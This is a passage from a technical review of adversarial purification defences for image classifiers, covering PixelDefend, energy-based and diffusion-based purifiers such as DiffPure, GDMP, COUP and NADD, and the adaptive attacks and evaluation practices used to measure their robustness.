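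They then turned the model into a purifier. It looks for the most probable image $x^*$ within a fixed distance of the input:

$$\max_{x^*}\;p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

An exact solution is out of reach, and a standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the probability more often than it raised it. PixelDefend therefore works greedily. It goes through the image row by row, in the order in which PixelCNN generates pixels, and treats each colour value as follows:

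1. PixelCNN computes a probability for each of the 256 possible values, given the values that PixelDefend has already purified.
2. PixelDefend discards every value that is more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ away from the one in the input.
3. It keeps the most probable of those that remain, and later predictions take this choice into account.

With $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}=16$, for example, an input value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The procedure never revises an earlier choice, so it does not in general find the most probable image in the permitted range.

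The range should be larger than the attacker's limit, or the purifier may not be able to undo the change, but a wide range lets the purifier alter the picture's content. Song and colleagues warn that a very large range would turn every input into the model's most probable image. Blau and Michaeli's noisy digits that became blanks are an example of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues used a range of 16 brightness steps against attacks with limits of 2, 8 and 16. They also tried leaving an image unchanged if its likelihood was above a threshold, but they set the threshold using knowledge of the likely attacks.

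Placing this purifier in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and raised accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks, at a limit of 8/255, from 0% to 46%. Combining the purifier with a simple form of adversarial training raised that figure to about 70%. These attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the classifier and purifier together, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long chain of pixel predictions. Ten hours of computation produced 100 images, none of which fooled the defence.

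Their own measurements complicated the low-probability explanation by showing that low likelihood alone is not enough to cause a misclassification. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations also moved images into low-likelihood regions, but the undefended classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly.

### Misclassified images within the generator's range

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked both defences. To get around PixelDefend's vanishing gradients, they ran the purifier normally but computed the gradient as though a simpler function had replaced it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%, so most of the original 46% had evidently come from the weakness of the earlier attack. PixelDefend also added no robustness when they placed it in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

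Athalye and colleagues' result on Defense-GAN bears on the general idea of projecting inputs onto a generator's range. They searched for a code $z$ whose generated image $G(z)$ looked like a given MNIST digit but was misclassified, and they found such images. Because $G(z)$ is already in the generator's range, a perfect search for the nearest generated image would return it unchanged, and the classifier would make the same mistake. They therefore rate the principle behind the defence at 0% accuracy.

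The working version did better because its search is imperfect. Given $G(z)$, gradient descent usually ends at a slightly different code, and this small error often restores the right label. Athalye and colleagues needed a further attack, again with approximate gradients, and it succeeded on only 45% of the images, leaving 55% accuracy. Relying on this remaining accuracy would be unwise, because improving the search to raise clean accuracy could also bring the system closer to the ideal version, which the earlier attack defeats completely.

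The experiment also shows that images can be misclassified without leaving the generator's range. A classifier's boundary is slightly wrong in places, and a generator can produce some of the images that are misclassified as a result. Restricting the input to images the generator can produce gives the attacker fewer to choose from, but it doesn't correct the boundary. A more capable generator may not help either, because it could produce more of the images the classifier gets wrong as well as more of those needed for clean accuracy. The direct evidence comes from one generator on handwritten digits, but the argument applies to any purifier that leaves realistic images unchanged.

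### Energy-based purifiers and the number of steps

An energy-based purifier changes the whole image a little at a time. Starting with the attacked image as $x_0$, it repeats the Langevin update

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla E(x_k)+\tau\,n_k,\qquad n_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\tau$ sets the step size and $n_k$ is fresh noise. After $K$ updates the classifier receives $x_K$.

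If such a chain runs for long enough, the distribution of its images approaches the model's own distribution, whatever image it started from. This removes the influence of the attacker's change, but also that of the original photograph, so the purifier becomes useless. However, a chain can stay near its starting point for thousands of steps, because it seldom crosses the barriers between low-energy regions. During this period it can remove the attacker's fine pattern while the picture still shows the same object. The defender has to choose a $K$ within this period, much as a user of DiffPure has to choose the noise level $t^*$.

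Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, measured the effect of the number of steps by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. More steps helped until about 2,000, and they chose 1,500 as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computing time. Even against attacks that ignored the purifier, accuracy rose from 0.01% with 10 steps to 78.91% with 1,500.

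Long runs are useful only if the images remain realistic, and with most energy-based models they do not. The usual training produces models whose images look good after a short run but become garish and oversaturated after a longer one. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu therefore trained in two phases. They used Adam, a popular fast optimiser, until short runs looked realistic, then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate until long runs looked similar. An otherwise identical model trained with Adam throughout could not keep clean accuracy high over long runs, which also limited its robust accuracy. Its short-run images were nearly as good, so comparing those images would hardly have distinguished the two models.

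The result is random, so the same input can receive different labels on different runs. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu therefore average the classifier's outputs over many parallel chains. Some images still changed label from run to run when about 10 chains were averaged, but were consistently classified correctly with about 150. With too few chains, an evaluation may count a chance misclassification as a successful attack. Averaging takes a lot of computation, however, since one prediction with 150 chains of 1,500 steps requires 225,000 evaluations of the energy gradient.

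The defence reached 84.12% clean accuracy and 54.90% robust accuracy under l-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255. Without the defence, the classifier had 95.30% clean accuracy and no robustness. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu list robust accuracies of 45.8% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and 62.5% for the best later version. An earlier purifier that also used Langevin updates reached 0.48% in the same comparison, so the updates alone do not explain the result.

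The attack adapted to the defence by averaging gradients over several random runs. It treated the purifier's output as equal to its input when computing gradients, rather than backpropagating through the 1,500 updates. An attack with more accurate gradients could lower the 54.90%, but the figure was still much stronger evidence than the original tests of Defense-GAN and PixelDefend had provided.

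### Training an energy-based model for a chosen run length

The defence in *Stochastic Security* used a model that remained stable for 100,000 steps or more, although purification took fewer than 2,000. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argued that this stability was unnecessary and that requiring it made larger datasets impractical. They trained separate models for synthesis, defence and density modelling, which aims to get the model's probabilities right over the whole space of images. By their estimate, synthesis needs roughly 20 to 200 steps, defence about 1,000 to 3,000, and density modelling 50,000 or more.

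All three models have the same training objective. Each training update compares a batch of real images $x^+$ with a batch of images $x^-$ sampled from the model, and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x_i^+)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x_i^-).$$

Descending this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy only in regions that the samples reach. If training uses only chains that have run for a few hundred steps, it doesn't raise the energy of the unrealistic images that a chain would reach after 2,000 steps, so longer chains drift into them.

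Running every chain for thousands of steps at every update would be far too slow, so Hill and colleagues keep a bank of partly finished chains. At each update they take a batch from the bank, advance it by about 100 steps, use the results as the sampled images, and put them back. With probability $p$, they replace a returning image with a fresh starting image. With $K$ steps per update, a chain runs for $K/p$ steps on average before it is replaced. For $K=100$ and $p=0.05$, the average is 2,000, about the length the defence needs.

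Earlier versions of the network produced most of the steps in the bank's chains, so the chains resemble runs of the current network only if its parameters have hardly changed since. The learning rate for the defensive model therefore falls in stages from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$. When Hill and colleagues kept it high, images lost their realism within 1,500 steps even though the bank worked as before.

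For CIFAR-10, the energy function in all three cases is the discriminator of an existing GAN without its usual normalisation, so the architecture needed little change.

| | Synthesis | Defence | Density modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new chains | Generator trained alongside the energy model | Fixed, pretrained generator | Fixed, pretrained generator |
| Steps per training update | 100 | 100 | 100 |
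| Replacement of chains | Probability 0.5, with a cap of two rounds | Probability 0.05 in the text, 0.025 in the appendix | After a burn-in of 50,000 to 75,000 steps and a period in a second bank |
| Learning rate | Constant | Falls in stages | Falls in stages |
| Steps when in use | 350 | 1,500 in the text, 2,000 in the appendix | 100,000 or more |
| Result | FID 22.1 | 79% clean accuracy, 56.7% robust accuracy | FID 49.2 after 100,000 steps |

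#### Short runs for synthesis

A model for synthesis has to create images from scratch, so Hill and colleagues train a generator together with the energy model. The generator produces an image, Langevin updates improve it, and the generator then learns to produce the improved version directly. In earlier work on this scheme, every chain of updates started from an image made by the current generator. If the generator's images were all alike, a short chain could not make them more varied, and training became unstable. Hill and colleagues instead draw some of the starting images from a bank, which also stores each image's latent code so that the generator can still learn from the pair.

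This brought FID on CIFAR-10 to 22.1, compared with 25.1 for the best earlier energy-based model in their table, 21.7 for the GAN whose architecture they had borrowed, and 3.2 for a diffusion model. On unconditional ImageNet, they report better scores than two GANs trained with similar resources.

#### Middle-length runs for defence

The defensive model always receives an image, so it never has to create one. During training, its chains can therefore start from real photographs or the outputs of a good pretrained generator, and the model learns to keep the images realistic for the required time. Hill and colleagues note that researchers had overlooked this option because most of them wanted to synthesize images, which is trivial if sampling starts from a realistic one. A comparison of image quality would barely show the change in training.

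On CIFAR-10 the model reached 56.7% robust accuracy, 1.8 percentage points higher than *Stochastic Security*, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower, at 79%. More importantly, Hill and colleagues scaled the defence to ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, using a larger discriminator network as the energy function. On these images the defence reached 68.4% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. Two fast variants of adversarial training in the same comparison had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 43.4%, but lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% and 64.4%.

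These figures are for an l-infinity limit of 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet. Hill and colleagues also ran a stronger attack on 1,600 images, with four times as many steps and twice as many random runs per gradient, and robust accuracy was 38%. They describe this as consistent with the main result, but the difference of almost four points is about three times the sampling error, so an even stronger attack might reduce accuracy further.

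ImageNet purification took only 200 steps, a short run by the paper's own classification, but the step size $\tau$ was twice as large as on CIFAR-10. Without the energy gradient, the noise from $K$ steps would have a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt K$, which is $0.01\times\sqrt{1500}\approx0.39$ for CIFAR-10 and $0.02\times\sqrt{200}\approx0.28$ for ImageNet. These values differ much less than the step counts do. The middle-length category is therefore a guide to what these models need, but the exact step counts do not carry over from one dataset to another.

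#### Long runs for density modelling

For density modelling, the sampled images in the training gradient should come from the distribution that the chains eventually settle into. A chain that has just started does not meet this condition, so Hill and colleagues use two banks. New chains spend 50,000 to 75,000 steps in a burn-in bank, where they have no effect on training, and only then enter the bank that supplies the gradient. Hill and colleagues also add two fixed terms to the energy. One comes from an already trained model and the other is a Gaussian term that discourages extreme pixel values:

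$$E(x)=E_\theta(x)+E_{\theta_0}(x)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x\|_2^2.$$

The fixed model $E_{\theta_0}$ drifts towards oversaturated images on long runs, so the part still in training, $E_\theta$, learns to correct the drift.

On CIFAR-10, FID was 49.2 after 100,000 steps and 51.7 after a million. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, it was 82.3 and 77.8. Image quality therefore hardly changed over the last 900,000 steps on either dataset. Each value was computed from 5,000 images, and small samples raise FID, so these values cannot be compared directly with the 22.1 for synthesis, which used 50,000 images.

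A high likelihood on test images would not have established this. Suppose 1% of a model's samples come from the true distribution and the other 99% are meaningless patterns. The log-likelihood of a real image is then at most $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats lower than under the true distribution, or only about 0.002 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Hill and colleagues make the general point and also find the problem in practice, where a normalising flow and a type of diffusion model also drifted away from realistic images over 100,000 steps.

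They wanted one model to serve all three purposes, but found that the aims conflict. Models with the best short-run images lacked the stability that a defence needs, while training for stability over very long runs made high image quality harder to achieve. This conflict is specific to how these models learn and may not apply to realism and robustness in general. It does mean that FID after a short run is a poor guide for choosing an energy-based purifier.

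### Shorter runs with a score network

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, point out that purification with over 1,000 sampling steps is computationally demanding even on modern hardware. They replaced the energy function with a score network, which directly estimates the gradient of the log-probability, $s_\theta(x)\approx\nabla\log p(x)$. For an energy-based model this gradient is $-\nabla E(x)$, so the network can replace the energy term in the update. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) describes Yoon et al.'s purifier as a short run of deterministic updates, which removes the need for long sampling. Without the random term, the update is $x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k s_\theta(x_k)$, where $\alpha_k$ is the step size.

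Later tests were less favourable. In the comparison of defences in *ADBM*, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 37.65% under l-infinity attack. This is lower than the figures for the long-run energy-based defences, but the attacks differed, so the gap alone does not show that longer runs are better.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues also tried purifying images with a score network, but gained no significant robustness. They took a pretrained network at its lowest noise level and ran Langevin updates from natural and attacked images. The images quickly became oversaturated, and clean accuracy collapsed before the updates had removed the attack. They suggest that this happens because a score network is trained without running any chains, so its training has no equivalent of the replacement probability to control how long it stays stable. The trial shows that a good score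 network is not automatically a purifier, but it does not test the deterministic rule of Yoon, Hwang and Lee, because it added noise at every step.

### Purifying poisoned training data

An attacker may also mount a poisoning attack, making small changes to some or all of a classifier's training images so that the finished classifier misbehaves, either on particular targets or in general. The labels can remain correct, so a person inspecting the data might notice nothing. A purifier can process the training set before training begins, so it doesn't slow the finished classifier. PureEBM and PureGen, two methods from 2024, do this with sampling dynamics like those above.

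At test time, every image that the purifier spoils is an error. When the purifier cleans a training set, a few spoiled images matter little if the classifier still learns the classes from the rest, so the defender can perhaps accept a larger loss of faithfulness. But the purifier also needs training data, which may itself be poisoned. *ECLIPSE* (2024) therefore assumes that the defender has a very small set of clean images. The method enlarges this set, trains a diffusion model on it, and uses the model to purify the suspect data. Gaussian noise covers some poisons more easily than others, so no single noise level suits them all, and a further module removes what remains. The paper reports better results than ten other defences and includes an adaptive attack on its own method.

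*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) returns to GANs for speed. It encodes each image as a grid of entries from a finite codebook and rebuilds the image from those entries. A small change to the image often leaves the selected entries the same and so disappears, much as rounding removes a small difference between two numbers. A GAN loss in training keeps the rebuilt images natural. The paper reports poison success rates between 0% and 1.64% with 91% to 95% clean accuracy. It also reports running 50 times faster than diffusion methods, because each image needs only one pass through the network. However, an attacker who knew the codebook could try to change an image just enough to select a different entry.

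## How diffusion purification works

Unlike the energy-based purifiers, DiffPure adds a limited amount of noise to the attacked image in a single step, and a diffusion model then removes it in stages. Nie and colleagues reasoned that the attacker's change is a fine local pattern that a little noise should cover, while the broad structure of the image survives more noise and lets the model rebuild the rest. Success depends mainly on the noise level $t^*$ from which the model starts denoising.

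### The algorithm

Given an attacked image $x_a$, DiffPure works as follows:

1. It draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and computes $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the value that belongs to $t^*$.
2. It starts the diffusion model's reverse process from this noisy image and runs it down to time 0.
3. It gives the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

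Nie and colleagues measure time from 0 to 1, so $t^*=0.1$ corresponds to step 100 of the usual 1,000. Their reverse process is a stochastic differential equation,

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\left[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\right]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w,$$

in which time runs backwards. The score network $s_\theta(x,t)$ estimates the direction in which images with noise level $t$ become more probable, and $d\bar w$ is fresh noise. They solve the equation in steps of 0.001, so purification at $t^*=0.1$ needs 100 evaluations of the network. The DDPM sampler does nearly the same thing in discrete steps. If the noisy image came from a clean one and the network were perfect, the output would be a posterior sample.

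Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs further training, so Nie and colleagues used published diffusion models and standard classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with $t^*=0.125$, the same purifier kept robust accuracy at 70.0% under l-infinity attacks limited to 8/255, 70.9% under l2 attacks limited to 1, and 55.0% under the pixel-shifting attack StAdv. These figures come from the attacks available in 2022, and stronger ones later reduced DiffPure's l-infinity accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 50%.

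### Two theorems about the noise

The first theorem concerns the distribution $p_t$ of clean images after noising to time $t$ and the corresponding distribution $q_t$ of attacked images. Nie and colleagues compare them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)$, which is the average of $\log(p_t/q_t)$ over images from $p_t$ and is zero only if the distributions are identical. They prove that

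$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\mathbb E_{p_t}\left\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\right\|_2^2\le 0 .$$

The proof starts from the equation that describes how any density spreads as the process adds noise. Both distributions obey this equation, so the terms for the shrinking of the image cancel, and only the squared difference between the gradients of the two log densities remains. The divergence therefore falls until the distributions coincide, and for any tolerance above its value at time 1, there is a time at which the divergence is within that tolerance.

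This result shows that noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but not how quickly. It also holds for any two distributions that meet some mild conditions, such as those of cat and dog photographs, so noise brings classes closer together too. A defence therefore needs a noise level that removes much more of the attack than of the information that identifies the class.

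The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\epsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change. The second term covers the noise from both directions of the process, with $C_\delta$ slightly larger than $\sqrt{2d}$ for an image of $d$ values. The third covers the movement due to the score network, assuming its output never exceeds $C_s/2$ in length. The second and third terms grow with $t^*$, which gives a formal reason to keep the noise low.

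The bound is too loose to show that purification helps, so evidence for a good $t^*$ has to come from experiments. The bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged, and Li and colleagues point out that it can never fall below the size of the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image at step 100, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the second term alone is about 27, whereas an attack at the 8/255 limit has a length of at most 3.5.

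### The choice of t*

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much lets the model invent an image of another class. When Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. The best values were about 0.1 for l-infinity attacks, 0.075 for l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, and 0.15 for StAdv. (Their text gives the first two the other way round, but their main results use these settings, and they explain the order by saying that the l2 attack disturbs the image least.)

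They also compare some pairs of settings. They measured the robust accuracies below with the attack from *Stochastic Security*, which averages gradients over random runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT) but only approximates the purifier's gradient. Later attacks are stronger. The l-infinity limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| Task | t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as measured in 2022 |
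|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.075 | 91.03% | 77.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.1 | 89.02% | 81.40% |
| CelebA-HQ, glasses or none | 0.4 | 93.87% | 89.47% |
| CelebA-HQ, glasses or none | 0.5 | 93.77% | 90.63% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling or not | 0.4 | 89.78% | 55.73% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling or not | 0.5 | 87.62% | 59.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra noise lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised robust accuracy by four. Face images tolerated far more noise, probably because they are larger and detecting something like glasses depends on coarse features. The same increase in noise reduced clean accuracy more for smiles than for glasses. A good $t^*$ therefore depends on the images, the attack and the distinctions the classifier has to make.

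The noise level that gives the highest robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. Using a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy kept rising as they added forward steps, while clean accuracy kept falling. The rise cannot continue indefinitely, since a purifier that starts from pure noise returns a random image. But the peak that Nie and colleagues found may partly reflect an attack too weak to exploit what remained of the perturbation at moderate noise levels.

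### How much of the attack the noise covers

Nie and colleagues describe the increasing noise as washing the perturbation out. For CIFAR-10, the noise at step 100 is about five times as large as an attack of 8/255. In the standard linear schedule, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and multiplying the first hundred factors $1-\beta_t$ gives $\bar\alpha=0.897$. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.897}=0.321$, while the attack changes a value by at most 0.063.

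The noise hides the attack less well across the whole image than in a single value. If the attack changes all 3,072 values by the full 0.063, its length is $0.063\times\sqrt{3072}\approx3.48$, which noising shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.897}$ to 3.29. The noised clean image and the noised attacked image follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and their centres are $3.29/0.321\approx10.3$ standard deviations apart. The KL divergence between them is half the square of this distance, about 53 nats. An observer who knew both images could tell which one a noisy image came from with an error rate of roughly one in seven million.

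The attack's 3,072 small changes add up along one direction, but the noise is random, so its standard deviation along that direction stays at 0.321. Reducing the separation between the two noisy images to one standard deviation would take about 500 steps, when the image has only 28% of its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96. An l2 attack with a limit of 0.5 moves the image a much shorter distance. At step 100 it separates the two noisy images by only about three standard deviations, which fits the finding that l2 attacks need less noise.

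The calculation above compares one clean image with its attacked version, while the theorem compares whole distributions. The divergence between two distributions cannot exceed the average divergence between their paired members, so the distributions differ by at most about 53 nats at this noise level. They may differ by far less, because a noised attacked image can resemble a noised version of some other clean image. The calculation is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the noisy image still holds some trace of the attack, so the attack is not completely "washed out".

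The denoiser must therefore remove much of the perturbation itself. On average, the noisy image favours the attacked version over the clean one by a factor of $e^{53}$, so an ideal denoiser returns the clean version only if its model of real images favours that version by an even larger factor. This is less demanding than it sounds, since 53 nats spread over 3,072 values is 0.025 bits per value, and PixelDefend found that attacked images did have much lower likelihoods. But an attacker who knows the diffusion model can look for changes that keep the image's likelihood high under that model, and at step 100 the noise alone would not hide them.

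### Guidance towards the input

Adding more noise removes more of the attack but lets the output drift further from the original photograph. One way to limit this drift without reducing the noise is to pull the image back towards the input during denoising. GDMP, a purifier that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this by adding a term to each reverse step that reduces the distance between the current image and the input.

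However, the received image is the attacked one, so guidance toward it restores the attack along with the content. Li and colleagues tested GDMP, which uses guidance, and DiffPure, which does not, on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier and an attack that took 200 gradient steps, each averaged over 20 random runs. Clean accuracy was 93.16% with guidance and 92.5% without it, while robust accuracy under l-infinity attack was 22.07% with guidance and 42.2% without. The gap was about as large under l1 attack (28.71% against 44.3%) and l2 attack (35.74% against 60.8%). Other differences between the two methods may have contributed, but one would expect this pattern if guidance kept the purified image too close to the input.

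This loss of robustness looks much smaller under weaker attacks. Under the kind of attack used in the table above, Zhang and colleagues list 76.22% robust accuracy for GDMP and 81.40% for DiffPure, a gap of about five points. GDMP's clean accuracy in that comparison was 4.5 points higher, so guidance could have seemed a reasonable compromise.

Two results from Nie and colleagues also suggest that keeping the purified image close to the input weakens the defence. They purified faces with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it from that code. In the test with glasses, the autoencoder had 99.43% clean accuracy, higher than DiffPure, but 0.00% robust accuracy, presumably because it rebuilt the attack along with the face. In a separate experiment, they ran Langevin updates with a diffusion model's score network and an adjustable pull towards the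 attacked image. The weakest pull they tried worked best.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes GDMP's poor results to pushing the purified image too close to the attacked original. A useful guide would have to preserve the photograph's content but not the attack, and the purifier has no direct way to separate the two.

### Guidance by classifier confidence

COUP, a purifier by Zhang and colleagues, adds the classifier's confidence to the objective. Pulling the image towards the input keeps its pixels similar, whereas COUP's confidence term only keeps the image a clear example of some class, so the purifier can alter the pixels that carry the attack.

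COUP also skips DiffPure's first step, which adds noise to the attacked image. It instead treats the attacked image as a noisy image at time $t^*$ and starts denoising. Zhang and colleagues argue that the forward noise serves none of their aims and may change the meaning of the picture. Without it, the network receives a cleaner image than those it was trained on at that noise level, and is likely to treat some fine detail as noise. The process is still random, because each reverse step adds fresh noise.

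The best weight on the classifier's term was $\lambda=1$. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes $\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$ equal to $\log p(x\mid y)$ plus a constant. With this weight, the purifier therefore moves the image towards typical members of class $y$, the class the classifier currently ranks first.

In the comparison that included GDMP, COUP had 90.04% clean and 83.20% robust accuracy, both one to two points higher than DiffPure. Placing COUP in front of an adversarially trained classifier also raised robust accuracy from 70.90% to 77.15% under one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. On these figures, guidance by confidence avoids the loss of robustness that comes with guidance towards the input. But GDMP also looked acceptable under attacks of this strength. Its full loss of robustness appeared only under stronger attacks, which Li and colleagues did not try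 on COUP.

### NADD: more noise with a correction

Nguyen and colleagues return to using the input as a guide but limit when and how the purifier uses it. They want the purified image to lie in a ring around the input, close enough to keep its class but not so close that it reproduces the attack. They call the method NADD, for "noise-amplified diffusion defence", because it starts from a far higher noise level than DiffPure.

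NADD uses a type of diffusion model called EDM, which adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the image. On CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ goes up to 16, compared with about 0.34 in the same units for DiffPure at step 100. At $\sigma=16$, the clean and attacked versions of an image are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the noise hides the attack. It also hides nearly all of the image's content, which the purifier has to recover from the input.

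To do this, NADD draws a random offset $u$ with a length between 0.75 and 1.0 and adds it to the received image $x_a$ to form a target. In each of the early reverse steps, it then mixes the target with the image $x^{\text{den}}_i$ that ordinary denoising would have produced:

$$\hat x_i=(1-w_i)\,x^{\text{den}}_i+w_i\,(x_a+u).$$

The weight $w_i$ falls slowly as the noise level $\sigma$ falls, and becomes zero once $\sigma$ drops below a threshold (0.585 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10), after which the model denoises without correction. NADD also adds random noise to the network's input at each reverse step.

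The results depended heavily on when the correction stopped. When Nguyen and colleagues continued it to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the adversarial perturbation, an extreme form of GDMP's problem. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks but lowered clean accuracy. When they varied the initial noise $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 32, robust accuracy rose until $\sigma=16$ and then fell, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

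It is not entirely clear from the formulas how much the extra noise contributes. The weight is $w_i=((t_i-t_1)/t_N)^b$ with $b=0.03$, where $t_i$ is the current noise level, $t_1$ is close to zero and $t_N$ is the highest level in the schedule. For any $t_N$ up to 80, the weight is at least 0.86 in every corrected step. Two such steps reduce an initial noise level of 16 to at most about 0.3, and a third reduces it to about 0.04. By the stopping point, the image is therefore mostly the attacked input plus a small offset. This offset is shorter than a full-strength l-infinity attack, which has a length of 1.74 even when pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the clean original may lie outside the ring.

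On this reading, much of the protection comes from the uncorrected steps at the end, where the network receives an almost noise-free image and processes it as if its noise level were 0.585. COUP starts its denoising in much the same way. The gain from raising the initial noise suggests that the earlier steps also contribute, but the experiments do not show how.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove bounds on the distance between the input and the corrected image, but the inner bound is very weak. For a schedule of 38 steps, it guarantees a distance of about 0.005 with about 0.5% probability, while the ring in the experiments starts at 0.75.

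NADD was tested against AutoAttack and against PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random runs. NADD's schedule is short enough to compute gradients through the whole purifier. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and one classifier architecture. For comparison, it includes a 2023 purifier by Lee and Kim, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times, and a network that Gowal and colleagues trained adversarially in 2021.

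| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.06% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |

NADD leads the other purifiers under both attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also note that it beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, but this comparison favours the purifier. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the lower of the two figures is the better estimate for each defence. By that measure, adversarial training scores 63.38% and NADD 59.52%. Against l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, NADD's lower figure is 81.03%, compared with 78.80% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture and 83.59% for Lee and Kim's purifier.

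On ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, NADD reached 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues call the robust accuracy a record, but the previous best purifier in their comparison reached 42.15%, and with 512 test images a difference of two points is about the size of the sampling error. They report only AutoAttack results for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy almost 12 points higher than PGD did under the same limit, so the ImageNet result may also be too high.

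## How the robustness of purifiers is measured

The choice of attack affects measured robustness even more for some purifiers than it did for NADD, and a better attack has lowered robust accuracy by 50 percentage points or more. When a purifier precedes the classifier, an attack such as PGD has to calculate its gradient through the purifier's long, random computation. Many published tests only approximated this gradient, which made the purifier look more robust than it was. Researchers also disagree about how to score a defence that may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

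### Computation, memory and randomness

DiffPure evaluates its network 100 times to purify one CIFAR-10 image. A 200-step attack that averages each gradient over 20 random runs therefore needs 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 network evaluations per image, and as many backward passes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that even with 30 evaluations per purification, one such experiment takes almost ten days on a single high-end graphics card.

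Memory is often the tighter limit. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, normally stores the intermediate results of every network evaluation until the backward pass has used them. In Lee and Kim's experiments, a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold these results for at most 20 denoising steps.

Randomness is a further difficulty, because a change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. The usual remedy is EOT, which averages the gradient over many runs. If $T(x,\omega)$ is the purified image for input $x$ and random draws $\omega$, and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker follows

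$$g(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x,\omega_n)),y\big).$$

An average over too few runs is still noisy. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) repeatedly estimated the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image. The estimates grew more alike as the number of runs per estimate increased, up to about 64. Most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20.

### Approximate and exact gradients

EOT still requires a gradient for each run. If $z=T(x,\omega)$ is the purified image, the chain rule gives

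$$\nabla_x L=J^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y),\qquad J=\frac{\partial T(x,\omega)}{\partial x}.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each purified pixel responds to each input pixel, and most of the cost lies in computing its effect.

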